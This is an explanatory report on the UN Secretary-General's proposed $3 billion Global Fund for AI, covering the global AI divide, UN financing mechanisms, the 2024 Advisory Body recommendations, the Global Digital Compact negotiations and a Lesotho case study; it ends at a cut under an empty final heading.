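# António Guterres's proposal for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI

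## The AI divide and how the UN raises money

The Global Fund for AI is a proposed international fund that would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries, so that people there can use artificial intelligence (AI) and adapt it to their own needs. António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, called for it on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. According to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026), he set a target of $3 billion. The UN also calls it the "Global Fund on AI". It is unrelated to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

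The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and speaks for the organisation, but his call for a fund does not create one, and he cannot make a government or a company pay for something new. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres said he was "encouraged by the General Assembly", where each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* shows that the Assembly had only asked him for "innovative voluntary financing options" that it would then consider, and had not voted for a fund.

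### Computers, chips and money

The AI divide is the gap between countries that can build, adapt and use AI and those that lack the computing power, data, skills or institutions to do so. No single number measures all of it. The available figures count different things, and several show a gap between two countries and all others, including rich ones.

Computing power, or compute, is the most often measured part of the AI divide. Developers need it to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Training is the long calculation that turns data into a model. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less power per question but continues for as long as anyone uses it. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a group of 40 experts who assess evidence on AI for the UN examined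 the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, private and public. The United States had 75 per cent of the clusters' combined computing power in 2025, China 15 per cent and the rest of the world 10 per cent.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives those shares for March 2025, so they are more than a year and a half old. They also cover only publicly known clusters. The same study puts China's share at about 40 per cent at the start of 2022, with the caveat that thin data may have produced that peak. A cluster's location also does not determine who can use it, because many owners rent out their machines over the internet.

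Oxford researchers found that 33 countries host AI computing that the public can rent, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 of those countries have hardware fit for training models, while the other nine can only run models that are already trained. Brazil is the only South American country on the list, and South Africa is the only African one. The count leaves out machines that a university or ministry keeps for itself, so a country missing from the list may still have some compute. The NZ Herald, also using Oxford data, put the number of countries at 32, or about 16 per cent of the world's nations.

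Some rich countries also lack the computing power to train advanced AI. *The geography of AI compute*, a pilot study by the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, found public cloud compute suitable for training advanced systems in 13 of the organisation's 38 member countries. Four more had only enough to run such systems, and the other 21 had none. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, names Australia, Italy and South Korea among the American allies without any major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. But an Italian or Korean company can rent computing power abroad, and it has the money, internet connection and engineers to use it. A low-income country often has none of these, so the lack of a data centre is a poor measure of the divide on its own.

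Buying chips is hard even with money in hand. According to the United Nations panel, single companies hold 80 per cent or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain: ASML in Europe for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in East Asia for making the leading chips, and NVIDIA in the United States for designing them. A new buyer of modest size has to wait behind much richer customers. In early 2026, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle were together investing about $650 billion a year, a rate that reaches $3 billion in less than two days. That total covers all their buildings and equipment, not just AI.

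Figures for what reaches poorer countries are much weaker. Guterres told an audience in Shanghai in July 2026 that many developing countries receive "just a trickle" of private AI investment. IPS's *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026) quotes the remark but gives no amount. Scoop's *AI's $4.8 Trillion Future* (2025) includes a popular statistic from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, account for 40 per cent of the world's private investment in research and development. That figure covers research of every kind, including drugs and cars, so it does not measure AI investment specifically.

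### Skills and connections

AI skills and everyday use are spread more evenly than computing power. More than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). One in five job vacancies in generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, was in a middle-income country. Both shares are low for countries with roughly three quarters of the world's people, but they are well above the 10 per cent of computing power held outside the United States and China. AI-related job postings are also growing faster in middle-income countries, up 16 per cent in upper-middle-income countries and 11 per cent in lower-middle-income ones, against 2 per cent in high-income countries, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025).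 In low-income economies, however, the World Bank found adoption "very limited".

Many people in those economies cannot use a chatbot because they are offline. ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimated in November that 2 billion people are offline and 6.3 billion, or 76 per cent of the world's population, use the internet. The share online is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones. These figures count people who actually go online, whereas 97 per cent of humanity lives within reach of at least a 3G mobile signal. Many of those still offline must therefore face an obstacle other than coverage, which may be price. A basic mobile data plan costs 6.1 per cent of average income in the least developed countries, the UN's list of the poorest and most vulnerable states, against a world median of 1.2 per cent. Guterres said in Shanghai that "one-third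 of humanity" was offline, but on ITU's revised figures the share was already down to 26 per cent in 2025.

### What it takes to use somebody else's model

Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping a country acquire the skills, equipment, data and institutions to do something for itself. An obvious objection to doing this for AI is that poor countries have no clear reason to spend money on chips. Hardly any country needs to train its own rival to ChatGPT, and anyone with a phone and an internet connection can already use ChatGPT.

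Much ordinary use of AI should not require local capacity. Some local capacity is more useful where ready-made products don't suit the local language or crops, or where patient records may not leave the country. A ministry or university can then download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it acquired in training. The download may be free, but running the model requires hardware. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 16 gigabytes of memory, which one good graphics card can hold. A model with 400 billion fills 800 gigabytes, which requires at least ten data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus steady electricity and cooling. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), his reply to the Assembly's request, Guterres likewise distinguished between using or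 customising a model, which takes small-scale compute, and creating an advanced one, which takes large infrastructure.

Engineers next adapt the model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training briefly on a smaller set of local examples. In many languages, hardly anyone has collected such examples. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the United Nations panel cites an estimate that just over 1,000 have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI systems. Safety suffers as well as quality, since models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Someone local has to notice when that happens and keep testing the system after the consultants leave.

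The evidence that this effort works is encouraging but limited. The panel mentions a health assistant built into one country's national health app that sorted patients at first contact with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a similar foreign product, but this is a single comparison in one setting. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it saved thousands from blindness because a care network already existed to treat the people it flagged. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations (2026) press release, "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist." If Gill is right, a fund that bought only hardware would waste much of its money.

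Whether countries should own or rent their compute is disputed. Renting is cheaper at first, and it spares a small country from owning chips that become outdated within a few years. But the panel warns that countries that depend on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI "while losing practical control" over its standards and safeguards. A supplier can also withdraw the service. For the countries with the least capacity, the United Nations' 2025 financing report supports a minimal local facility supplemented by cloud services. According to the report, aid, philanthropy or the country's own revenue would pay for them, because private investors would earn too little for the risk.

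### Dues, gifts and pooled funds

Aid through the UN comes from one of two kinds of income. The first is assessed contributions, which are members' dues. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among members, using a scale that starts from each country's share of world income and gives a discount to poor and heavily indebted countries. Each member's share must be between 0.001 per cent and 22 per cent, which is what the United States pays. A member that falls two years behind loses its vote in the Assembly unless the other members excuse it. These dues cover the regular budget, which the Assembly set at about $3.7 billion for 2025; peacekeeping has a separate budget. A $3 billion fund would equal about four fifths of the regular budget, and members who already pay late seem unlikely to agree to add it to their dues.

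Voluntary contributions are whatever governments, foundations, companies or individuals choose to give. The UN's children's agency and its World Food Programme rely on them entirely. Donors can attach conditions or stop giving. The Fund belongs in this category, as the word "voluntary" in the Assembly's request implies. Some voluntary money may have to be repaid. In the United Nations' 2025 financing report, "funding" means money that nobody has to repay, such as grants, while "financing" also includes loans, guarantees and the purchase of shares. A total for "financing" may therefore include a good deal of debt.

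When several donors want to fund the same thing, they often pay into a single account, called a pooled fund, which gives out grants under common rules. A country that receives a grant deals with one set of forms instead of a dozen, and a small donor can take part without running projects of its own. But donors can no longer choose the individual projects or take public credit for them, so many governments prefer to keep their money separate.

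In a pooled fund, a steering committee usually chooses the grants, while a separate administrator holds the money, passes it on and collects the reports. The committee includes donors, UN agencies and sometimes recipient governments. Within the UN, the administrator is commonly the Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office, a unit of the UN Development Programme that normally charges 1 per cent of what donors pay in. The World Bank does a similar job as trustee for some large funds outside the UN, including the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria.

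The UN's financial regulations let the Secretary-General accept voluntary contributions that fit the organisation's aims and open a trust fund to hold them, with a report to the committee of experts that reviews UN finances for the General Assembly. The Assembly must consent if a gift would create extra costs for the UN. Guterres could therefore in principle have opened a fund for AI on his own authority, but he could not have moved dues into it or required anyone to pay.

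A General Assembly vote would give such a fund a firmer mandate but would not by itself supply the money. The Assembly approved the Central Emergency Response Fund, which pays for urgent relief after disasters, in its present form in 2005, and that fund still depends on what donors offer each year.

### Pledge, contribution, disbursement

Announcements about funds tend to conflate pledges, contributions and disbursements, which can happen years apart. A pledge is a promise of money, a contribution is money that a donor has paid into the fund, and a disbursement is money that the fund has paid out to recipients. Suppose a government pledges $100 million over four years and transfers $25 million in the first, and the fund sends $10 million of that to a national AI centre. A minister can truthfully cite $100 million even though the centre has received only $10 million, another $15 million is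 still in the fund, and the remaining $75 million depends on budgets that the donor's parliament has yet to pass.

In-kind contributions, which are goods or services given instead of cash, make the sums even harder to compare. A cloud company that says it has donated $20 million in computing credits has usually valued them at its list price, which is more than they cost the company to provide. Credits may also expire unused, and they cannot cover other expenses, such as teachers' salaries.

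## 2023 and 2024: an advisory body proposes the Fund and governments ask for options

When Guterres called for the Fund in New Delhi, the idea had been in UN documents for almost two years. In 2024, experts he had appointed to advise on governing AI recommended a fund. That same year, diplomats negotiating an agreement on digital technology in New York included a fund in their first draft, removed it about three months later, and eventually asked Guterres for ways to finance the same work.

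### The Advisory Body and its seven recommendations

Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) on 26 October 2023, for 12 months. He chose its 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but served as individuals, so what they wrote did not bind their employers. The chairs were James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Carme Artigas, who had run Spain's AI policy as a state secretary. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, was also a member. Some of the people who proposed the Fund therefore worked for companies whose help it would later have to seek.

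Their task was to recommend how countries should govern AI together, and Guterres invited them to consider a new international agency for it. In the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which came out on 19 September 2024, they decided against an agency for the time being. Governments had shown little appetite, they wrote, "for an expensive new organization". They made seven more modest recommendations:

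1. A scientific panel would report every year on what AI can do and what risks it brings.
2. A policy dialogue would let governments and others compare their approaches to AI twice a year.
3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and look for gaps.
4. A capacity development network would link training centres affiliated with the UN.
5. A global fund for AI would help countries that cannot otherwise get compute, data and models.
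6. A global data framework would set common principles for the data that developers use to train AI.
7. A small AI office at UN headquarters would support the other six.

The members described the text as a majority consensus, which none of them had to endorse in full.

### A floor under the AI divide

The Advisory Body wanted the Fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", which would give every country a minimum but would not close the gap with the leaders. The members said they were not promising compute "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". They knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model. Five such runs would cost $350 million, the least they thought the Fund would need in a year.

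So the advisory body planned for cheaper things. The Fund would provide shared computers on which developers could fine-tune existing models or train small and medium-sized ones. It would also pay for a library of models, curated data sets in fields where no company has a reason to collect them, and "sandboxes", which are controlled settings for trying out a system before release. It would support tools for testing safety and research into linking computers and models in different places. All of this was meant to serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 aims that UN members set themselves for 2030.

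The Advisory Body gave the example of a model that trains farmers in their own language. A small team might take an open model from the library, book time on the shared machines, fine-tune the model on a farming data set and run the safety tests before anyone relied on its advice. The team would pay a "reasonable" fee towards maintenance and running costs. The Advisory Body did not say what would happen to a team that could not afford the fee.

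The Advisory Body also had political aims. It argued that building AI capacity together might get countries used to cooperating, which could soften the rivalry between powers. It also argued that countries with different rules might agree on common templates for data and models if money came with them. Both effects are plausible, but the Advisory Body offered no evidence for either.

The list did not include internet cables, phone masts or power lines. In an August 2024 UN survey published by the Advisory Body, about 70 experts rated what holds poorer countries back. Weak technological and communications infrastructure scored 4.46 out of 5, about the same as lack of compute at 4.44. The Advisory Body's members called basic digital infrastructure a prerequisite and endorsed others' calls to invest in it. In low-income countries, where most people are offline, the Fund would have depended heavily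 on others to make that investment.

### Who would pay and who would decide

The Fund would take money and in-kind contributions from public and private sources. Companies could donate training programmes, staff time, compute, models or data, or supply them at a discount. The Advisory Body estimated the need at between $350 million and $1 billion a year, and noted that this was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023. It called the figures "indicative" and gave no calculation. It also included in-kind contributions in the figures without separating them from cash, so a fund could reach the lower figure mostly through cloud credit and have little money to pay teachers.

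An independent board would run the Fund, with members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. The proposed scientific panel could advise it. The Advisory Body left open how many seats each group would have, who would appoint the members, and whether recipient countries would be guaranteed a seat. These questions matter because a cloud company could donate compute to the Fund while one of its executives helped decide what sort of compute the Fund should offer.

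The members pointed to several models for running the Fund day to day, without choosing one. The models included CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of machines that none would build alone; Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries; and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The members also suggested learning from commercial services that rent out computer time. The proposed AI office would work out the details, consult governments, industry and civil society, and aim to finance the first projects within six months of the Fund's creation.

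### The case against relying on existing funds

The Advisory Body believed that no global fund had both the scale and the mandate needed, and it gave two examples. The first was the Joint SDG Fund, which pools money for UN work on all 17 goals and received $57.7 million from about 16 donors in 2023. Even the low estimate for AI was six times that. The second was the fund's stream for digital transformation, which opened in 2023 and had financed one project, worth $250,000, split equally between two UN agencies. By the end of that year only 2.27 per cent of the money had been spent, though the stream was at most a year old.

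The other example was the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership, which by the Advisory Body's count had invested $10.7 billion in more than 80 countries by the end of 2022. Despite this scale, it had no specific mandate for AI and focused on broadband, digital public services and data.

Governments could have given the Joint SDG Fund more money or asked the World Bank to add AI to its programme, and the Advisory Body did not explain why that would fail. Its better argument for a new fund is that the Joint SDG Fund gives money only to UN entities, never directly to governments or communities, and does not finance projects that cross borders. Those rules would exclude a computing centre shared by several countries, which is the kind of project the Advisory Body most wanted to fund.

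One of its figures also counts against the proposal. Private companies had given the Joint SDG Fund a total of $83,155 since 2017, with nothing in 2023 or in 2024 up to the time of writing. A technology company may be more willing to give computing credits to an AI fund than cash to a general one, since the credits cost it less and may win it customers. Still, the Advisory Body presented no other record of corporate giving to such a fund.

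### How the Fund fell out of the drafts

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024 as an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations. Their first draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) of 1 April, proposed a fund more than five months before the Advisory Body published its final report. Under this draft, the Assembly would have asked Guterres to use his own authority to set up a "Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development". The Fund was to start in 2025 with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions.

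That was smaller and simpler than what the Advisory Body would recommend. The target was less than a third of the Advisory Body's lowest estimate for one year, and the Secretary-General would have been in charge instead of an independent board.

Governments gave their first reactions on 5 April. According to the automated summary in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), they were interested but wanted to know what the Fund would add and what it would cost. Several warned more generally against new bodies that would duplicate existing ones. Uganda, speaking for the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, called the draft's AI proposals "a good basis". It pressed harder on technology transfer, and complained that the draft qualified it with words like "voluntary".

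The ambassadors kept the Fund and the $100 million in the United Nations draft of 15 May. The draft of 26 June no longer included the amount, the 2025 launch or the phrase about the Secretary-General's authority. It would still have required Guterres to establish a fund, consult possible donors and report on progress within 12 months.

Fifteen days later, the ambassadors dropped the Fund from the draft. The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, proposed only to "invite" Guterres to develop "innovative financing options" for the Assembly to consider. The ambassadors put this draft under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects by a deadline. Global Radar's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024) reports that several objected by 16 July, including the European Union and the G77. The objections covered many subjects, and the drafts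 do not show who wanted the Fund kept or removed.

Talks continued into September, and the adopted paragraph is a compromise between the June and July versions. The invitation became a request, which is firmer. The paragraph again mentions a "Global Fund on AI", but only as a recommendation for Guterres to take into account. The words "voluntary" and "complementary" were new to the request.

### Reading the request

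Governments opened the paragraph by stressing the importance of more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy". They had added that phrase in July; the wording in June was "public and private investment". Rich countries were thus signalling, before any plan existed, that they did not expect to provide most of the money.

Governments then asked Guterres to work "in consultation with potential contributors and the United Nations system", which covers only donors and UN agencies. Developing countries would give their views in the General Assembly, after the options had been drafted.

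Guterres had to produce "innovative voluntary financing options". In UN usage, "innovative" finance usually means money from outside ordinary aid budgets, such as guarantees, special bonds or partnerships with companies. A fund could be one of the options, but it didn't have to be. The word "voluntary" rules out paying from members' dues, and a compulsory levy on chip sales or AI companies would be hard to fit under it as well. The Fund's supporters did not lose much by this word alone, since the April draft had also relied on voluntary money. But under that draft the contributions would have gone into a named fund with a target and a starting date, and by September governments had dropped the fund, the target and the date.

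The options had to "take into account" the Advisory Body's recommendation, so Guterres had to consider a fund but could reject or redesign it. Governments had little time to study the recommendation. The Advisory Body had briefed them in March and April, but it published its report three days before they adopted the Compact.

The phrase "complementary to relevant United Nations funding mechanisms" addresses the complaint about duplication from the April meeting. With this wording, governments conceded that existing funds would stay as they were and that anything new would have to fit around them. That is in tension with the Advisory Body's view that those funds were inadequate. A government that didn't want a new fund could argue that a bigger digital stream in the Joint SDG Fund would be enough. All four drafts from April to July had named that stream as a place to pool money.

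Guterres was to submit the options "for consideration by the General Assembly at the seventy-ninth session", which ran from September 2024 to September 2025. The Assembly had to discuss the options but did not have to choose one, and it set no date for a decision. The April draft would have let Guterres go ahead without another vote. He may still have had the legal power to open a trust fund himself, but doing so before the Assembly had considered his options would have been a poor way to win its members' support. He answered the request in July 2025 with the 2025 financing report.

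In the same Compact, governments committed much more firmly to two of the Advisory Body's other ideas, a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which now exist. This is probably in large part because a panel of unpaid experts and a yearly meeting cost little. The South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, reports in *Global Digital Compact* (2025) that financing was "a key point of discussion" throughout the negotiations.

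Some press coverage overstated the outcome. Euronews (2024) reported that the Compact called on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund. The UN's own summary, in *Global Digital Compact*, more accurately described a promise to "consider options for a Global Fund on AI".

### Supporters and critics

Guterres backed all seven recommendations in a video message that accompanied the launch. "I fully support these recommendations", he said in the message, which the UN published as *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*. He urged governments to "be bold" at their summit that week, by which time the wording on the Fund was almost settled.

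The two chairs argued for the Fund in *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration*, published in The Strategist. They wrote that many countries lack computing power, representative data and skilled people, and that an AI divide would open up without help. They described the Fund more broadly than their report had, saying it would "build digital infrastructure" and foster entrepreneurship. A reader could easily have taken "digital infrastructure" to include broadband and power supply, which the report had left to others.

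In *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that had supported the Advisory Body's members in their work, called the recommendations piecemeal and doubted that they would attract enough support to matter. It also argued that the UN should be able to monitor risks and align standards before it helps countries get access to AI. The Advisory Body had partly met this point by including safety tests and governance tools in what the Fund would pay for. Putting standards first could also leave countries waiting a very long time for global agreement, while their people use foreign AI products.

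Bot Populi's *Global digital compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* also criticised governments for turning to companies and philanthropy to pay for AI capacity-building, arguing that reliance on markets had already failed to bring poorer people online. It cited a 2023 study by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, which found that 5 per cent of the world's people lived beyond the reach of mobile broadband and another 38 per cent lived within reach but did not use it. The comparison has limits, since commercial operators built most of the networks that cover the other 95 per cent. But it suggests that private investment tends to stop where customers cannot pay, and the Fund was intended for those places.

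## July 2025: what the money would buy

In a United Nations financing report dated 2 July 2025, Guterres argued that a new fund should concentrate on the countries with the least AI capacity and bring them up to a basic minimum within two to four years. They would then find it easier to borrow from development banks and eventually to attract private investors.

### Foundations and enablers

Guterres divided AI capacity into foundations and enablers. The foundations are compute, data sets, models and skills. The enablers are a national AI strategy and cooperation with other countries.

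The minimum compute infrastructure Guterres wanted every country to have included data storage, energy and a stable internet connection as well as processing power. The Advisory Body had left power lines and cables to others, and Guterres did not say how much of their cost the Fund would cover. In a country with frequent power cuts, power lines and cables could use up much of a grant.

He wanted datasets in local languages and in fields such as farming, health and education. He preferred to reuse models, with local engineers fine-tuning open or shared ones and a global collection of working examples showing them what others had tried. The skills he listed ranged from designing new models to adapting existing ones to using AI in an ordinary job. Because trained people may emigrate, he suggested incentives for graduates to stay and for experts abroad to help remotely.

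His evidence that training works is thin. He cited a five-module course that Germany's development agency runs for officials, and wrote that over 87 per cent of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". An official cannot implement a national strategy alone, so the figure may include everyone who had some part in implementing a strategy.

A national strategy is probably the cheapest item on the list, and ministries and donors need one to decide what else to pay for. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states (about 114 countries) had no AI strategy. Among the least developed countries, the share was 84 per cent. Guterres took both figures from a Stanford University index. He added that many countries with a strategy had no clear plan for carrying it out.

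Newer counts cover only some countries or measure something else. By 2026, more than half of Arab countries had a separate national AI policy, according to the annual review of the Sustainable Development Goals by ESCWA (2026), the UN's commission for Western Asia. Nearly all OECD countries have a strategy for AI in government, according to OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), but such a strategy is narrower than one for the whole economy. The worldwide share of countries without a national AI strategy has probably fallen since 2024, though neither count shows by how much.

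### Tiers 0 to 4

Guterres described five tiers of national AI maturity because the kind of money a country can attract changes as it advances.

| Tier | What a country has | What would move it up |
|---|---|---|
| 0, "AI nascent" | Usually no AI strategy; very little expertise; unreliable internet and electricity; few organised data sets | A strategy with a phased plan, a national AI centre, and basic compute, data, skills and ability to reuse existing models |
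| 1, "AI experimenters" | Often a strategy; some computers in universities or ministries; pilot projects in health, education or farming | More compute, a choice of priority sectors, and a few uses that clearly pay off |
| 2, "AI ready" | A national data centre or mid-sized cluster; a strategy in progress; the first start-ups | Larger compute and data systems, money for start-ups, and a place for AI in economic planning |
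| 3, "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI in government and business; stable power and internet; a skilled workforce | The ability to train large models, advanced hardware and frontier research |
| 4, "AI developers" | Its own foundation models, leading research and large domestic compute | None; it is already at the frontier |

The tiers have no scores or cut-off points, and Guterres did not assign any country to one. This spares governments a public label of "AI nascent", but also means that nobody can count the countries the Fund would serve. He expected tiers 0 and 1 to consist mostly of the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island developing states. The UN counts 92 members in those three groups and classes them as vulnerable.

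The 92 countries are a poor proxy for tier 0. They include Singapore, which UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* lists among the developing countries that rank high for readiness to use new technologies. They also include landlocked Uzbekistan, which is investing $200 million in government data centres with NVIDIA chips, according to Digital Watch's *Regional Leaders Discuss AI-Ready Digital Infrastructure*.

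Guterres attributed the lack of private money in tiers 0 and 1 to returns that were too low for the risk. An investor who builds a data centre has to earn the money back by selling computing time. In a tier 0 country, few customers can pay for it, power cuts force the owner to run generators, and lenders charge more because of political and currency risk. Farmers who get better advice may gain a great deal, but they pay the data centre nothing. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford white paper, also finds little commercial incentive at the earliest stage, but it proposes adding loans to governments to the aid, philanthropy and public revenue that Guterres relied on. A loan is a risky way to pay for a language data set that will never earn any income.

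Lesotho, a small landlocked country in southern Africa, recently signed a $6.2 billion memorandum of understanding with the American company Convalt Energy for a hydropower plant and an AI data centre. According to *Lesotho's Mountain Gamble* (2026), Convalt has yet to arrange the financing, and construction will not start before 2029. Convalt's largest completed project is an 8-megawatt facility in India. The data centre would also serve regional and international customers. Lesotho's rivers are what attract investors, and the deal alone would do little to help a Lesotho ministry use AI.

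### The minimum, and how Lesotho might reach it

Guterres used the term "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for the least a country needs to start using AI. It consists of basic skills, compute, data and models, a national strategy and international collaboration, along with enough policy and technical support to experiment safely. He thought a country at this level could run pilot projects in public services, write better-informed laws and take a real part in international talks on AI standards.

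Guterres gave no number of chips, engineers or hours of recorded speech, so a government could not tell from his report when it had reached the minimum. He also expected the minimum to be "of similar scale across contexts" at first. That is believable for a strategy or a small cluster of computers, but much less so for training people, since Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and Ethiopia has more than 130 million.

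Lesotho, for example, fitted the description of tier 0 fairly well in July 2025, though this is an inference and not a UN classification. It has about 2.3 million people and has been on the UN's list of least developed countries since 1971, with an average income of $1,184 a year in the 2024 review, according to UN DESA's *Country profile* (2025). Broadband covers the whole country, but Digital Watch's *Open Forum #54 Advancing Lesothos Digital Transformation Policies* describes continuing problems with prices and access to devices. In some areas people travel long distances just to charge a phone, according to ITWeb Africa's *Lesotho pushes for equitable AI future*. Lesotho had no finished AI policy in July 2025.

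Guterres's path to tier 1 starts with a strategy and a national AI centre, but he did not specify the order of the remaining steps. Velasco and colleagues found no published study showing the order in which a poor country should invest in data, algorithms and compute. One sensible order for Lesotho follows.

1. The government writes a strategy, picks two or three uses, such as advice for farmers, and works out what they would cost.
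2. It opens a small national AI centre, perhaps inside a university, and hires people to train others and manage shared equipment.
3. The centre gathers and cleans the data for the chosen uses, including text and recorded speech in Sesotho, the national language.
4. Its engineers rent computing time, fine-tune an open model on that data and test the result for errors and unsafe advice.
5. A few districts try the service, and the centre measures how many people use it and whether the advice helps.
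6. The government then buys a small cluster if the pilots show enough demand, and keeps renting if they do not.

International cooperation would matter throughout. For example, Lesotho and South Africa could share the cost of collecting Sesotho speech, since it is an official language of both countries. By the end, Lesotho would have a strategy, some compute, a few pilots and a small group of professionals, which is roughly what Guterres described as tier 1.

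Lesotho has begun much of this with UN help but without the Fund. On 17 August 2026 it published an AI policy and opened a five-day workshop on a national strategy and a data centre plan, according to CADE's *Lesotho moves from AI policy to national strategy and digital infrastructure planning* (2026). The acting prime minister, Nthomeng Majara, asked officials to consider costs, water, energy and skills before deciding, according to the Government of Lesotho's *DPM Commends Advancing Digital*. In September, Prime Minister Samuel Matekane said Lesotho was the first country to use the UN's blueprint for national AI and data strategies, according to the Namibian Sun's *Lesotho becomes first to implement UN AI Blueprint* (2026). Whitehead's *Lesotho Is First to Apply UN AI Blueprint* (2026) reports that the government is working out what compute it needs before deciding what to build.

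Some of the later steps have started too. In October, Lesotho joined an African alliance that works on AI, data and digital skills, according to the Government of Lesotho's *Lesotho Joined a Continental Alliance to Advance AI, Data and Digital Skills*. The government has also developed AI chatbots for farmers, announced in *Through New Artificial intelligence (AI)-Powered Chatbots Developed by Lesotho Government*. The national data centre was still being planned at the time, so at least some pilots do not need one.

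### Dividing $3 billion

Guterres wrote that an "initial commitment" of $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years, and help some of them progress towards tier 2. A commitment is a pledge, so the Fund might have received much less than that by the end of the period.

If the Fund divided $3 billion equally among the 92 vulnerable countries, each would get about $33 million, or roughly $8 million a year over four years. With $1 billion, each would get about $11 million, or roughly $3 million a year. If only the 44 least developed countries shared the money, each would get about $68 million from $3 billion or $23 million from $1 billion. Equal shares for each country would vary widely per person. A $33 million share would come to about $14 per inhabitant in Lesotho, about 25 cents in Ethiopia and more than $3,000 in Tuvalu.

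Whether $33 million is enough depends on what a country buys. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* reports that Microsoft spent $10 billion on 462,000 advanced NVIDIA chips. That works out to about $22,000 per chip, so the chips for a cluster of 100 would cost $2.2 million, though a small buyer would probably pay more. Servers, networking, cooling, backup power and several years of engineers' salaries might bring the total to between $5 million and $10 million. This is a rough estimate, and local conditions could change it a lot.

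The other items cost less than a data centre. Training 500 people at an assumed $5,000 each would cost $2.5 million. For language data, the African Next Voices project used a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation to record about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 African languages. A national centre might cost about as much as Rwanda's AI Scaling Hub, which works on health, farming and education. Velasco and colleagues report a pledge of $7.5 million for the hub. With the cluster, the total is roughly $17 million to $22 million.

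A $33 million share could plausibly cover the minimum and leave something for the strategy and running costs. An $11 million share would be too small, because training, language data and a national centre alone would cost about $12 million. A country receiving that amount would have to scale those down and also rent or share its compute. Neither share would fund anything on the scale of Uzbekistan's $200 million programme.

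Sharing may be the better choice even with plenty of money. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* reports that one panellist at a session on public funding for compute estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year (a GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) and has access to 5 per cent of that. A hundred chips running all year supply 876,000 GPU hours, about a third of the continent's estimated need. This suggests that 92 national clusters of 100 chips would be idle most of the time, though the estimate may be low, since people would try more projects if compute were cheap and easy to get.

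Martin Tisné, another panellist, warned of underused "white elephant" data centres. Tsado and Miller, who founded organisations that promote AI in Africa, also warn that new data centres there could sit empty without affordable chips, relevant data, demand and reliable power. The Advisory Body's plan for shared machines avoids part of this problem. A government that wants its own data centre could easily read Guterres's emphasis on a minimum for each country as support, although that emphasis does not rule out sharing.

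Guterres did not show how he reached his range. He gave no unit prices and did not say how many countries would be in the cohort or how the money would be divided between compute, data and training. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* page lists five reference documents that accompany his report, including one on strategic pathways for AI capacity-building, but none of their titles mentions costs.

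The $1 billion to $3 billion range may come from the Advisory Body's estimate that $350 million to $1 billion was needed each year, although Guterres did not mention a connection. Over three years, the middle of his two-to-four-year period, that estimate comes to between $1.05 billion and $3 billion. If the range did come from there, neither it nor the annual estimate has a published calculation behind it. The Advisory Body's estimate also included in-kind contributions, so the need for cash could be lower.

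### Whether electricity and connectivity should come first

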